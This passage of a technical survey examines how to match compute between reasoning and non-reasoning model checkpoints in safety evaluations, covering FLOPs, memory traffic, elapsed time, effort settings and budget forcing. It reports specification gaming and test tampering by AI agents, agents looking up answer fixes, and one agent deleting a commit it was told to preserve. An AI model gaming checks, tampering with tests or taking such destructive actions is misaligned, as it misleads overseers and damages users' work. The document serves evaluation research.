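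Price is the obvious substitute, since vendors publish it. If two checkpoints have the same rates per token, equal spending amounts to token matching with the prompt included. If the rates differ, the difference may come from the vendor's profit margin, the level of demand or a discount for reused prompts. If a vendor charged twice as much per token for the reasoning version of a model with an unchanged architecture, equal spending would give that version half the tokens and about half the FLOPs. A vendor can also change its prices without changing the weights. Equal price is therefore a suitable basis for a company deciding what to buy, but it is weak evidence about how training changed a model.

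For models that the evaluator runs, *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure of hardware use that doesn't depend on a vendor. It multiplies the number of graphics processors (GPUs) by the time taken and divides by the number of tokens generated. The result isn't a count of arithmetic operations, so it changes with how the evaluator sets up the machines.

### Two studies that measure compute

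*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, December 2025) plots accuracy against estimated FLOPs for 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. The FLOPs estimate covers the prompt, attention and active experts. Each model wrote until it stopped by itself or filled its context window, so the plots show how much compute each model uses at its natural output length. This is useful, but it isn't a comparison at equal compute.

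Accuracy rose with FLOPs and then levelled off, at under 10¹⁶ FLOPs per question on the easier benchmarks and at much higher counts on the harder ones. Mixture-of-experts models generally had the best accuracy for the compute they used. For the Qwen pair, the benefit of reasoning depended on the task. The Thinking checkpoint beat the Instruct checkpoint by 83.3% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, but both scored 95.3% on grade-school problems.

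For 97% of the models, wrong answers used more compute than correct ones. Equal average FLOPs, like equal average tokens, can therefore hide a large mismatch on the hardest tasks. As with the length-sorted samples discussed earlier, the extra computation didn't necessarily cause the errors.

The FLOPs figures from Prucs and colleagues may be too high for two reasons. They report that attention's share of the total rises from about 2% at 512 tokens to 35% at 16,000 and over half at 32,000. These shares seem to count attention as 4ℓdT², twice what a model needs to generate a chain token by token. Their table of model dimensions also lists a feed-forward width of 6,144 and eight active experts for the Qwen pair. In their formula, those numbers give over 14 billion active parameters in the feed-forward layers alone, not the 3 billion in the model's name. If they used that width, they overstated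 the compute for both Qwen checkpoints several times over. That would barely affect a comparison between the two, but it would exaggerate their compute relative to dense models.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert et al., October 2026) comes closer to matching compute. It tested open models on school mathematics problems in 15 languages. For models that let users switch reasoning on or off, an appendix compares the gap between accuracy in English and in other languages under the two modes at a given compute budget. At a fixed budget, running a larger model without reasoning often narrowed the gap more than running a smaller one with reasoning, though reasoning still gave the largest reduction overall.

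The comparison is between two modes of the same weights, so it measures the effect of reasoning at run time, not of reasoning training. It also shows that "the same compute" does not specify what the evaluator may trade for reasoning. Enevoldsen and colleagues could trade reasoning for model size. An evaluator comparing two checkpoints of the same size cannot, so the non-reasoning checkpoint can use up the budget only by writing longer answers or more of them.

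### Memory traffic

FLOPs are a poor guide to how heavily the hardware is used, because text generation is usually limited by the speed of reading memory. At every step, the chip must read the weights and the stored context (the keys and values of all earlier tokens). Singh calculates from manufacturers' specifications that an Nvidia H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating one sequence at a time requires only about one operation per byte read, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

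When a server generates several sequences in a batch, it reads the weights once per step for the whole batch but reads each sequence's stored context separately. That context gets longer as the chain does, so the total amount of context read while generating a chain grows with the square of its length, as attention computation does.

Suppose the example model uses 16-bit numbers and its attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, each 128 numbers wide. The weights take up 64 GB, and the keys and values for a 16,000-token context take up about 4.2 GB. If nothing else is running on the machine, the single chain reads the weights 16,000 times while the 16 parallel samples read them 1,000 times, so the chain moves 16 times as many bytes. On a busy server with 32 sequences in every batch, the chain moves only about twice as many bytes because many requests share each weight read. The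 chain uses 1.15 times as many FLOPs in both cases.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, propose a budget that includes memory traffic. They multiply the number of bytes read by the number of operations the chip could do in the time it takes to read one byte, then add the result to the ordinary FLOPs to get equivalent FLOPs, or eFLOPs. They leave out weight reads, assuming that a large batch makes them negligible, and count reads of a shared prompt once for all samples.

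Counting eFLOPs instead of only FLOPs changed the conclusions about Qwen3 models on AIME 2024. With only FLOPs counted, every model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters was the best choice at some budget. With eFLOPs, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones even at low accuracy, and only the two largest models benefited from chains of more than 10,000 tokens. Small models lose their advantage because their stored context is large for their size. For Qwen3-0.6B, the stored context for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 GB, almost three times the 1.2 GB of the model's weights.

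*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists the size of the stored context as a measure of resource use, alongside FLOPs. For two sibling checkpoints that write one chain each, equal memory means equal tokens under either memory measure, since both depend only on length. Both measures make long chains look much more resource-intensive, relative to parallel samples, than FLOPs do.

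### Elapsed time

Equal elapsed time is the rule users would recognise, since they notice how long an answer takes. It also favours parallel samples the most. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generated 22.7 tokens per second. At that speed, a chain of 16,000 tokens takes almost 12 minutes, while 16 samples of 1,000 tokens generated in parallel can finish in about 44 seconds.

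Wang and colleagues compared one long chain with a majority vote over several shorter ones on the MATH-500 benchmark. The single chain needed about one-ninth as many tokens to reach a similar accuracy, but the parallel samples reached it 1.6 times faster. Going from 1 sample to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10% and took almost no extra time. At 64 samples the gain was small, and the growing stored context began to slow the machine.

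The ranking of the two strategies therefore depends on whether the budget is measured in tokens or seconds. It also depends on training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained in long reasoning, gained little from longer chains but still improved with more samples. So a time limit suits a non-reasoning checkpoint, because it allows many parallel samples and such a checkpoint benefits more from extra samples than from longer chains.

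For the example model, the choice of rule decides how many 1,000-token samples are equal to one chain of 16,000 tokens:

| Matching rule | Samples of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Output tokens | 16 |
| FLOPs | 18 |
| eFLOPs | about 105 |
| Elapsed time, 16 samples running at once | about 256 |

The eFLOPs row uses Singh's figure of 281 operations per byte for Nvidia's B200 chip. The last row assumes that a step takes as long for 16 samples as for one, and more hardware would raise the number further. The effect of 256 samples on a measured disposition depends on how the evaluator combines them.

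### The same outputs at different speeds

Elapsed time also depends on factors unrelated to the checkpoint, such as the number of GPUs. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model ran only 1.7 times faster on average on four GPUs than on one, so each token used about 2.4 times as much GPU time. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was slower on several GPUs than on one. Elapsed time also varies with the number of other users on a server, since a larger batch serves more people but can make each wait longer.

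Speculative decoding changes the speed even more directly. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the large model gives a proposed token probability p and the draft model gave it probability q, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). For example, a token that the draft model proposes 60% of the time and the large model would choose 30% of the time is accepted half the time, so it appears in the output 30% of the time. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model proposes less often than the large model would choose them. The final text has the same distribution as text from the large model alone, so the model's dispositions stay the same while the elapsed time falls.

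The speed-up depends on how well the draft model predicts the large model's output. Wang and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 1.64 times for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. A draft model may predict one checkpoint's output better than the other's. The first checkpoint would then generate more tokens within the same time limit, for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, have the reasoning model draft its own answer instead of using a separate draft model. While it is still reasoning, the model uses a second copy of the request to draft an answer from the reasoning so far. It checks that draft when it has finished reasoning. This cut total time by up to 24.1% without reducing total FLOPs.

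Some ways of saving time change the outputs. Valluri and colleagues describe a related technique, suffix decoding, which reuses earlier stretches of text and accepts them if they match the model's top-scoring tokens, so its outputs only approximately follow the model's own distribution. Servers can also store the context at lower precision or delete parts of it, and Singh notes that both can reduce quality. Because these methods act on the stored context, they probably affect long reasoning chains more than short answers. An evaluator who matches on time should turn them off, because they could change the reasoning checkpoint's behaviour as well as its speed.

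### Agents and deadlines

Time limits are most tempting in evaluations of agents, which complete tasks over many steps by alternating between writing text and running commands. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) includes both tokens and elapsed time in its budget, partly because users of agents care about waiting time. A company that will stop its agents after 15 minutes should test them with that deadline. But when an evaluation is meant to show what training changed, a deadline can make checkpoints appear different when they aren't.

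Suppose two agents have 15 minutes to repair a program. The reasoning checkpoint writes 2,000 tokens per step and the non-reasoning checkpoint writes 200. At 22.7 tokens per second, ignoring the time that commands take, the reasoning checkpoint completes 10 steps and the non-reasoning one about 100. Suppose also that both would start tampering with the tests at step 15, after honest repairs had failed. The evaluator would catch the non-reasoning checkpoint but record a clean run for the reasoning one, although both have the same tendency to tamper. If speculative decoding then made generation 1.64 times as fast, the reasoning checkpoint would reach step 16 and the evaluator would see it tamper, even though its weights and output distribution had not changed.

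Like a short token budget, the deadline favours the reasoning checkpoint here. It would disadvantage that checkpoint if the good behaviour came late. For example, an agent might take a shortcut early and admit it in its final report, and a deadline that cuts off the report would make the agent look dishonest.

An evaluator can check for this problem by recording why each run ended and reporting each checkpoint's share of unfinished runs next to its rate of misbehaviour. If the reasoning checkpoint misbehaves in 5% of runs but 40% of its runs hit the deadline, the 5% is weak evidence about its disposition, however the evaluator scores unfinished runs. The evaluator can test this directly by repeating those runs with twice the time. If the rate rises, the original rate partly reflected speed. When the purpose is to compare training, a limit on tokens or steps is also easier to reproduce than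 a limit on minutes, because it doesn't change with the hardware or server load.

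## Equal effort settings across vendors

Giving models from different vendors the same effort setting does not ensure equal compute, because the settings are not measurable quantities like tokens, FLOPs or seconds. Many vendors offer settings with names such as low, medium and high, but each vendor decides how much reasoning its own "high" stands for, and the amounts can differ by more than a factor of ten.

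A non-reasoning checkpoint usually has no effort setting, so an evaluator can't match it to a reasoning checkpoint by effort label. The evaluator still has to choose an effort level for the reasoning checkpoint, and that choice can change its measured dispositions. Effort also matters when comparing successive versions of a model that both reason.

### How an effort setting reaches the model

The user sends the effort setting as a field in the request, alongside the prompt, and how it is implemented depends on the model. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the methods used by several open-weight models. Some use a line in the system prompt, some use a ceiling on tokens, and some use levels learned in training.

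OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). Qwen3 instead has a limit on reasoning length, and the software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches that limit.

Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a numerical effort value and a penalty for every token. In a simplified version of such training, an attempt receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and loses c for each token. If 2,000 more tokens would raise the chance of success from 70% to 80%, they add 0.1 to the expected reward and subtract 2,000c, so they increase the total only when c is below 0.00005. Using a larger c at lower effort values therefore trains the model to stop earlier at those values.

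During training, Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. In agent tasks, the budget covered tool-call text as well as reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and context windows, then distilled them into one model by training it to imitate them.

These differences matter when measuring dispositions. A ceiling only changes where the reasoning stops, while a trained level can change what the model writes from the first token. DeepSeek-V4's effort levels presumably come from different specialists. If one specialist had learned to cheat on coding problems and another hadn't, changing the effort setting could change how often the final model cheats, for reasons that have little to do with reasoning length.

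Vendors of closed models generally disclose less. However, Anthropic warns in its documentation (consulted by Sun and colleagues on 16 September 2026) that in agent tasks the effort setting also affects how much the model plans and how many tools it calls.

### One label, many amounts of reasoning

The clearest measurements come from *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models sort the papers cited in a survey article into a hierarchy of topics. The researchers ran eight models on 72 surveys at the lowest and highest effort settings each endpoint (the address that receives requests for a model) accepted. They used the same prompt throughout, allowed 65,536 tokens, and recorded the setting they sent and the average number of reasoning tokens returned.

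| Model | Lowest setting accepted | Reasoning tokens at lowest | Reasoning tokens at high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 0 | 4,091 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 0 | 2,541 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | minimal | 2,717 | 7,771 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | minimal | 10,182 | 10,164 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | minimal | 3,791 | 12,797 |
| Kimi K3 | minimal | 1,190 | 4,187 |
| Grok 4 | minimal | 970 | 924 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | minimal | not reported | not reported |

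At the "high" effort setting, Qwen3.8 Max wrote almost 14 times as many reasoning tokens as Grok 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more at "minimal" than GPT-5.6 Sol did at "high". The amount of reasoning under one label can also vary between models from the same vendor. GPT-5.6 Sol used 38% fewer reasoning tokens at "high" than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so an evaluator who compared the two at that setting to measure the effect of the newer training would also be comparing different amounts of reasoning.

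For DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4, the effort setting made almost no difference to length. If either model deceived at the same rate at both settings, that would not be evidence that reasoning has no effect on deception, because the amount of reasoning barely changed.

The endpoint for Claude Sonnet 5 reported zero reasoning tokens at both settings. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a missing count, since the model may well have reasoned without the endpoint reporting it. Its scores differed slightly between the two settings, but repeated runs at a default temperature would probably differ slightly too. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude this comparison as evidence about the effect of reasoning.

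An earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a worse problem. The endpoint accepted a flag that was supposed to control thinking but ignored it, so the thinking and non-thinking outputs were byte-identical on all 72 surveys. In a safety evaluation with the same fault, the two settings would show exactly equal rates of misbehaviour, and the evaluator might conclude that reasoning had no effect. Comparing a few raw outputs from each setting would catch this, and recording the returned token counts would catch subtler failures too.

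### Shared levels and missing off switches

Two labels can also stand for the same level. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, tested models available in September 2026 on data-analysis tasks set in a simulated food-delivery company. They looked for four levels in each model and found that several models had fewer:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
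| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | separate | separate | separate | separate |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | separate | separate | separate | separate |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | no effort setting | no effort setting | no effort setting | no effort setting |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | separate | separate | separate | same as high |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | separate | separate | separate | same as high |
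| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | separate | same as high | separate | vendor's maximum |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | separate | same as high | separate | vendor's maximum |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | same as high | same as high | separate | vendor's maximum |

An evaluator who asked all of these models for medium effort would run three of them at high. One who tested GLM 5.3 Flash at low, medium and high would get three samples from the same setting. The rates would probably be similar, and the evaluator might wrongly report that the model's dispositions are stable across effort levels.

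The choice of label can also change which model looks better. At low effort, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 21.6 points out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 19.5. At extra-high, DeepSeek averaged 25.4 and Sonnet 51.8. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each task once per setting, so the small gap at low effort could be noise, but the gap at extra-high is far too large for that. These scores measure capability, and a disposition could change less or in the opposite direction.

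Some models can't run with reasoning disabled, so they can't be compared with others at that setting. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey et al., 2026) tested models on locating small targets in screenshots and compared reasoning settings for six of them. Claude Fable 5 could run only at low or medium, while Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6 Flash could run with reasoning disabled or at medium, but not at low.

The low and medium settings in this study also worked differently. "Low" was the provider's low-effort configuration, with no separate cap on reasoning, while "medium" added a reasoning allowance of 1,024 tokens. Both capped each response at 2,048 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 located 68.7% of targets with reasoning disabled, 66.9% at low and 72.2% at medium. The small drop at low effort is statistically significant, since low effort corrected 22 answers and made 49 wrong. One possible cause is that reasoning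 without its own cap sometimes used up the response's whole token limit. Sacco and colleagues counted unusable responses as failures and didn't retry those that ran out of tokens.

All these requests also went through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to model providers. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran the open-weight models on Fireworks, and Sun and colleagues ran most of theirs on Together AI. A host could translate an effort label differently from the developer, or drop it. An evaluator should therefore name the host as part of the inference policy, even when the weights are public.

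### Higher effort can change an agent's strategy

Sun and colleagues show that in agents, higher effort does more than lengthen the same line of reasoning, so an evaluator may not be able to correct for it by counting tokens. They tested eight models on four benchmarks, two with single questions and two with agent tasks, and changed only the effort setting between runs of the same model.

Effort settings affect both the number of model calls and the tokens in each call. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of software-engineering tasks in real code repositories. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, going from low to extra-high effort raised the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. An evaluator who equalises only tokens per call therefore leaves much of the compute unmatched.

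The setting with the least reasoning can be the most expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it made 21.5 calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low", and cost 4.58 times as much at "none". Each call re-sends the growing record of the task, so the extra input tokens cost more than was saved on reasoning tokens.

The change in strategy matters more for dispositions. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, each repository's history could contain the developers' fix for the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most network access. The model still tried to look up answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high, but the block stopped those attempts. In the corrected version, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and all eight models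 solved fewer tasks at their highest effort.

Whether looking up the answer counts as specification gaming depends on what the task allows, but a safety evaluator might measure this kind of behaviour. Changing only the effort setting shifted its rate by 59 percentage points with the same weights. An evaluator who ran one checkpoint at low effort and its successor at extra-high could therefore find a gap that large even if training had changed nothing. These figures come from one model, and others may be less sensitive to effort.

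Agents also checked their own work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 verification steps at its lowest effort setting and 12.3 at its highest, counting only tasks it passed at both. The extra checking didn't always help. In one repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort it rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to preserve.

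Agents sometimes failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, when GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort, it solved five more tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. But each agent ran each task only once per setting, and when the researchers repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. The failures therefore don't show that higher effort made those tasks harder. Similarly, when testing dispositions, an evaluator who sees an agent behave well on a prompt at low effort and cheat at high effort has to repeat both runs before attributing the cheating to the setting.

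### Specification gaming before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran two easily confused experiments in the same eight environments. One compared checkpoints before and after reasoning training, and the other changed the effort setting of finished models.

In the data-entry environment, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring script checks only that each summary is correctly formatted and 200 to 500 characters long, so the model can pass by inventing a summary. In two coding environments, one easy and one hard, one unit test expects a wrong answer, so a program that passes every test has gamed the specification. Another environment checks whether an email assistant hides a message that recommends replacing the assistant.

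The checkpoint experiment had four pairs:

- DeepSeek V3 and R1
- Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2
- Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B
- Olmo 3 32B Think-SFT and Olmo 3 32B Think

The later checkpoint gamed more in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The two smallest increases were 32% for Olmo and 56% for DeepSeek. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose in seven of the eight environments.

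The increase averaged 301% in the three coding environments (the researchers count data entry as coding) and 43% in the other five. Relative increases depend heavily on the starting rate. A rise from 5% to 20% is a 300% increase and a rise from 35% to 50% is a 43% increase, though both are gains of 15 percentage points. The coding result may reflect low starting rates as well as a larger effect.

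Nothing in the paper suggests that the two checkpoints in each of the four pairs had equal compute. The appendix includes the prompts but no temperature, token limit or reasoning budget, so a reader can't tell how much more the later checkpoints wrote. These settings may be in the evaluation code, which the researchers released. The gap in reasoning probably varied by environment. The coding and email prompts include an instruction for every model to reason before it acts, so the non-reasoning checkpoints probably wrote some reasoning there. The multiple-choice prompt has no such instruction.

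The Olmo pair probably comes closest to a comparison at equal output length. Its earlier checkpoint had already learned to write long reasoning by imitating traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the later stage added preference training and reinforcement learning. The pair's 32% increase is therefore harder to attribute to longer output than the larger increases elsewhere. It could still understate the full effect of reasoning training, because the earlier checkpoint may have learned a tendency to game from the traces it imitated. The Olmo results also exclude data entry, since Ai2 hadn't trained these models to use tools.

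### Checkpoints that couldn't carry out the exploit

Some of the measured increase may arise because some earlier checkpoints were unable to game at all, a problem Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed in their more complicated environments. In data entry, a model has to work through a command line for up to 60 turns before it can submit anything, including an invented summary. In the hard coding environment, gaming requires passing the correct tests as well as the wrong one. A checkpoint that can't solve the problem will usually fail some of the correct tests, and the evaluation then records it as not gaming.

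A difference in ability could produce a large increase in gaming with no change in inclination. Suppose the earlier checkpoint succeeds in 40% of attempts when told to invent the missing summary, and the later one succeeds in 90%. If they game in 10% and 22.5% of ordinary runs, the relative increase is 125%, but each checkpoint games in a quarter of the cases where it is able to (10/40 and 22.5/90).

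Dividing by the success rate is only a rough correction, because it assumes that a model is equally willing to cheat on tasks it can and can't manage. Telling each checkpoint to carry out the exploit would be an easy way to measure how much of the 301% increase in coding could come from competence. Competence is a weaker explanation for the 43% increase elsewhere. In the multiple-choice environments, for instance, gaming only requires choosing the answer described in the prompt as high-scoring. The non-coding result is therefore better evidence of a change in disposition, even though it is smaller.

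The researchers also suggest that training may explain the difference. Developers train these models largely on mathematics and coding problems, so the models may have practised similar exploits there, or ordinary reasoning training may have carried over into gaming. The later checkpoints also mentioned facts relevant to gaming more often, such as that a submission could score well without the missing article. The researchers couldn't tell whether those checkpoints considered such facts more often or just wrote them down more often.

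### What "low" and "high" meant in the gaming study

The effort experiment used six closed models from 2025. "Low" and "high" meant different things for different models:

| Models | Low | High | Other setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 | 2,480 reasoning tokens | 16,000 reasoning tokens | no reasoning |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,480 reasoning tokens | 16,000 reasoning tokens | – |
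| Gemini 3 Pro | vendor's "low" | vendor's "high" | – |
| o3 | vendor's "low" | vendor's "high" | – |
| GPT-5 | vendor's "low" | vendor's "high" | "minimal" |

The researchers left out Grok 4, which gamed the most in their main results, because it had no effort setting. Even Google's two models used different controls, a number for one and a label for the other.

Gaming rose from low to high effort in all six models, though the rise was clear in only three. It was largest in the OpenAI models, which may be more sensitive to reasoning or may have a larger step from "low" to "high". The permitted reasoning rose 6.5-fold for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the others, people outside the vendor can learn the size of the step only by counting tokens. The direction of each result is therefore more informative than a ranking of the models by effect size.

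The two Claude models also show why "low" is a poor substitute for a non-reasoning mode. They gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. Their gaming rate fell with a small reasoning budget and rose again with a large one. This pattern would fit a mix of impulsive gaming, which a little reasoning prevents, and deliberate gaming, which requires more reasoning.

This experiment gives some evidence that training changed the models' disposition to game in the checkpoint pairs, in addition to any effect of longer output. If extra reasoning raises gaming only weakly, longer output probably can't account for increases of up to 170%. But no model appears in both experiments, and the effect of effort clearly differs between models. Running QwQ-32B and Qwen 2.5 32B at several matched lengths would test the explanation directly.

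### Same label, same tokens, or each model's own level

An evaluator comparing models from several vendors has three options: give every model the same effort label, choose labels that produce similar numbers of reasoning tokens, or run each model at its own default or maximum effort. Each option favours a different model, and the right choice depends on the behaviour being evaluated.

| Rule | Looks more accurate | Looks better if misbehaviour takes planning | Looks better if reflection prevents misbehaviour |
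|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | Model whose label gives more reasoning | Model whose label gives less | Model whose label gives more |
| Same measured tokens | Model that reasons more concisely | Model that reasons more wordily | Model that reasons more concisely |
| Own default | Model with the higher default | Model with the lower default | Model with the higher default |
| Own maximum | Model with the higher maximum | Model with the lower maximum | Model with the higher maximum |

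The entries describe tendencies, and they assume that the models are otherwise similar.

Using the same effort label is the easiest option but the hardest to defend, because it gives vendors control over the comparison. A vendor could halve the amount of reasoning behind "medium" and lower its model's measured rate of planned cheating without changing the weights. The method works best for two checkpoints from one vendor, provided token counts show that the label still corresponds to a similar amount of reasoning.

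Matching measured tokens is better for claims about training, but it often requires using differently named effort settings. In the results from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at "high", Kimi K3 at "high" and Qwen3.8 Max at "minimal" all used around 4,000 reasoning tokens. That is a reasonable match on length, but it compares the top of two models' ranges with the bottom of a third's. If Qwen's developers trained the model to answer quickly at "minimal", some of its behaviour there may come from that training. Some pairs, such as Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can't be matched at all, because Grok 4 used fewer than 1,000 tokens at both settings and DeepSeek V4 Pro used over 10,000 at both. These token counts apply only to sorting research papers.

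Running each model at its default effort setting is the right way to measure how it behaves in ordinary use. The comparison then includes each vendor's decision about speed and price, which can change from one month to the next, so the evaluator should record the date and, if the vendor discloses it, the effort level that the default corresponds to.

Running each model at its maximum effort setting helps find misbehaviour that takes planning. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of looking up fixes would be much easier to miss at low effort. But misbehaviour isn't always worst at maximum effort, as the two Claude models in the gaming study show.

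When only one checkpoint reasons, its effort level determines the size of the compute gap. The gap is usually largest at the maximum level, and a rise in gaming at that level is weak evidence about training. The gap is usually smaller at the lowest reasoning level, although even "minimal" on DeepSeek V4 Pro means about 10,000 tokens.

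## Cutting or extending reasoning to a fixed budget

Budget forcing sets the length of a model's reasoning directly, whereas an effort setting only influences it. The software running the model ends the thinking block at a chosen token count, or prevents the model from ending it sooner. An evaluator can then give two checkpoints nearly the same number of thinking tokens on every prompt, without discarding outputs that are too long or too short. However, the model has to answer at a point where it would not have stopped by itself, so it may behave differently than usual.

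### The procedure

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces to produce s1-32B, then used budget forcing to control how long the model reasoned.

To cut reasoning at B tokens, the software:

1. counts tokens as the model writes its thinking block
2. leaves the output alone if the model closes the block before token B
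3. otherwise adds the end-of-thinking marker at token B
4. adds a short answer prompt, such as "Final Answer:", and lets the model continue

To extend reasoning to B tokens, the software:

1. checks whether each new token is the end-of-thinking marker
2. removes the marker if it comes before token B, and appends a word such as "Wait"
3. repeats this whenever the model tries to stop, until the block has B tokens
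4. closes the block and lets the model answer

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a method that cuts long traces and extends short ones so that all have exactly the same number of thinking tokens. This is the strictest form of token matching, and it lengthens reasoning on easy prompts while truncating it on hard ones. If a checkpoint normally writes 500 tokens on an easy prompt and 10,000 on a hard one, an exact budget of 3,000 makes the easy trace six times as long and cuts the hard one after 30%.

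Studies differ in how they cut and extend reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) makes the cut less abrupt. At about 95% of the budget, it starts to raise the probability of a line break and of the end marker, and it forces both only at the limit. It also inserts "wait" at most once. Another method inserts no word and instead sets the end marker's probability to zero. If the marker had a probability of 95%, all other tokens together had 5%, so removing the marker makes each of them 20 times as likely. A continuation that had a 1% chance then has a 20% chance.

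The answer uses tokens as well as the reasoning, so evaluators must count both if the matching rule covers total output. *Budget Internalization* (2026) does this when it compares forced and ordinary outputs. Budget forcing also requires evaluators to intervene while the model is writing, so they mostly use it on open-weight models.

### Later tests of extension

Muennighoff and colleagues reported that extending reasoning raised s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) later found that the apparent benefit of larger budgets came mainly, and perhaps entirely, from cutting reasoning short at smaller ones. Repeatedly adding "Wait" to extend reasoning gave inconsistent results, and s1's performance rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. A graph of accuracy against forced budget can therefore slope upwards because small budgets lower accuracy, even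 if reasoning beyond the natural stopping point adds nothing.

*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a special token whose internal representation was trained for the purpose. The trained token helped more than "Wait" did, but it gave no statistically significant improvement over ordinary decoding where "Wait" gave none.

Forcing a model to continue can also add little reasoning. *Budget Internalization* tested this on a Qwen3.5-4B checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning under a 4,000-token budget, by deleting the final answer and end marker from its finished outputs, appending "Wait", and letting the model continue. The outputs grew by only about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens on average, even with a total limit of 64,000. Accuracy stopped improving at a limit of 16,000 tokens on two benchmarks and 32,000 on the third. An evaluator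 who used this method to match a checkpoint that naturally writes 20,000 tokens would probably fall far short, and would notice only by counting the tokens.

Some extended outputs never reach an answer. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways this happens. Either "Wait" interrupts the model before it has stated its answer, or the model keeps reasoning after the answer prompt until its tokens run out.

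### Why forced states are unfamiliar

During reinforcement learning, the model practises answering after thinking blocks that it closed itself, usually once it has reached some conclusion. A forced cut closes the block when the budget runs out, perhaps halfway through an equation. If the model would close its block at a point like that only once in a million attempts, even a training run with several million attempts would include only a handful of answers written from there, and the model would get almost no feedback on them. The model still answers after a forced cut, but it is extrapolating from other situations.

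Extending reasoning by appending "Wait" has a similar problem, because the word can change the model's decision as well as add tokens. Reasoning models tend to write "Wait" when they are about to correct themselves. If a model has just decided to report a failed test honestly, the most likely text after "Wait" is a reason to doubt that decision. The word may also lead a model that has decided to hide the failure to reconsider.

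The unfamiliar states also affect the two checkpoints unequally. In the hypothetical pair from earlier, a limit of 1,000 tokens cuts off only the reasoning checkpoint, so the evaluator would be comparing its truncated output with the other checkpoint's normal output. Extending the non-reasoning checkpoint to 6,000 tokens puts that checkpoint in unfamiliar states instead, since it was not trained in long reasoning. The mismatch is probably smaller when a checkpoint was trained with a token limit close to the evaluator's, because the model has learned to finish within it.

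### When a short budget does worse than no reasoning

*Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) shows how badly a reasoning model can do under a limit that is too short for it. Skywork-R1V3 is an open 38-billion-parameter model that reasons about images. Its developers tested it on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions that include images:

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Thinking, at most 1,024 tokens | 61.6% |
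| Thinking, at most 2,000 tokens | 67.7% |
| Thinking, at most 4,000 tokens | 72.3% |
| Thinking, at most 8,000 tokens | 75.2% |
| Thinking, at most 16,000 tokens | 76.0% |
| No thinking (263 tokens on average) | 68.9% |

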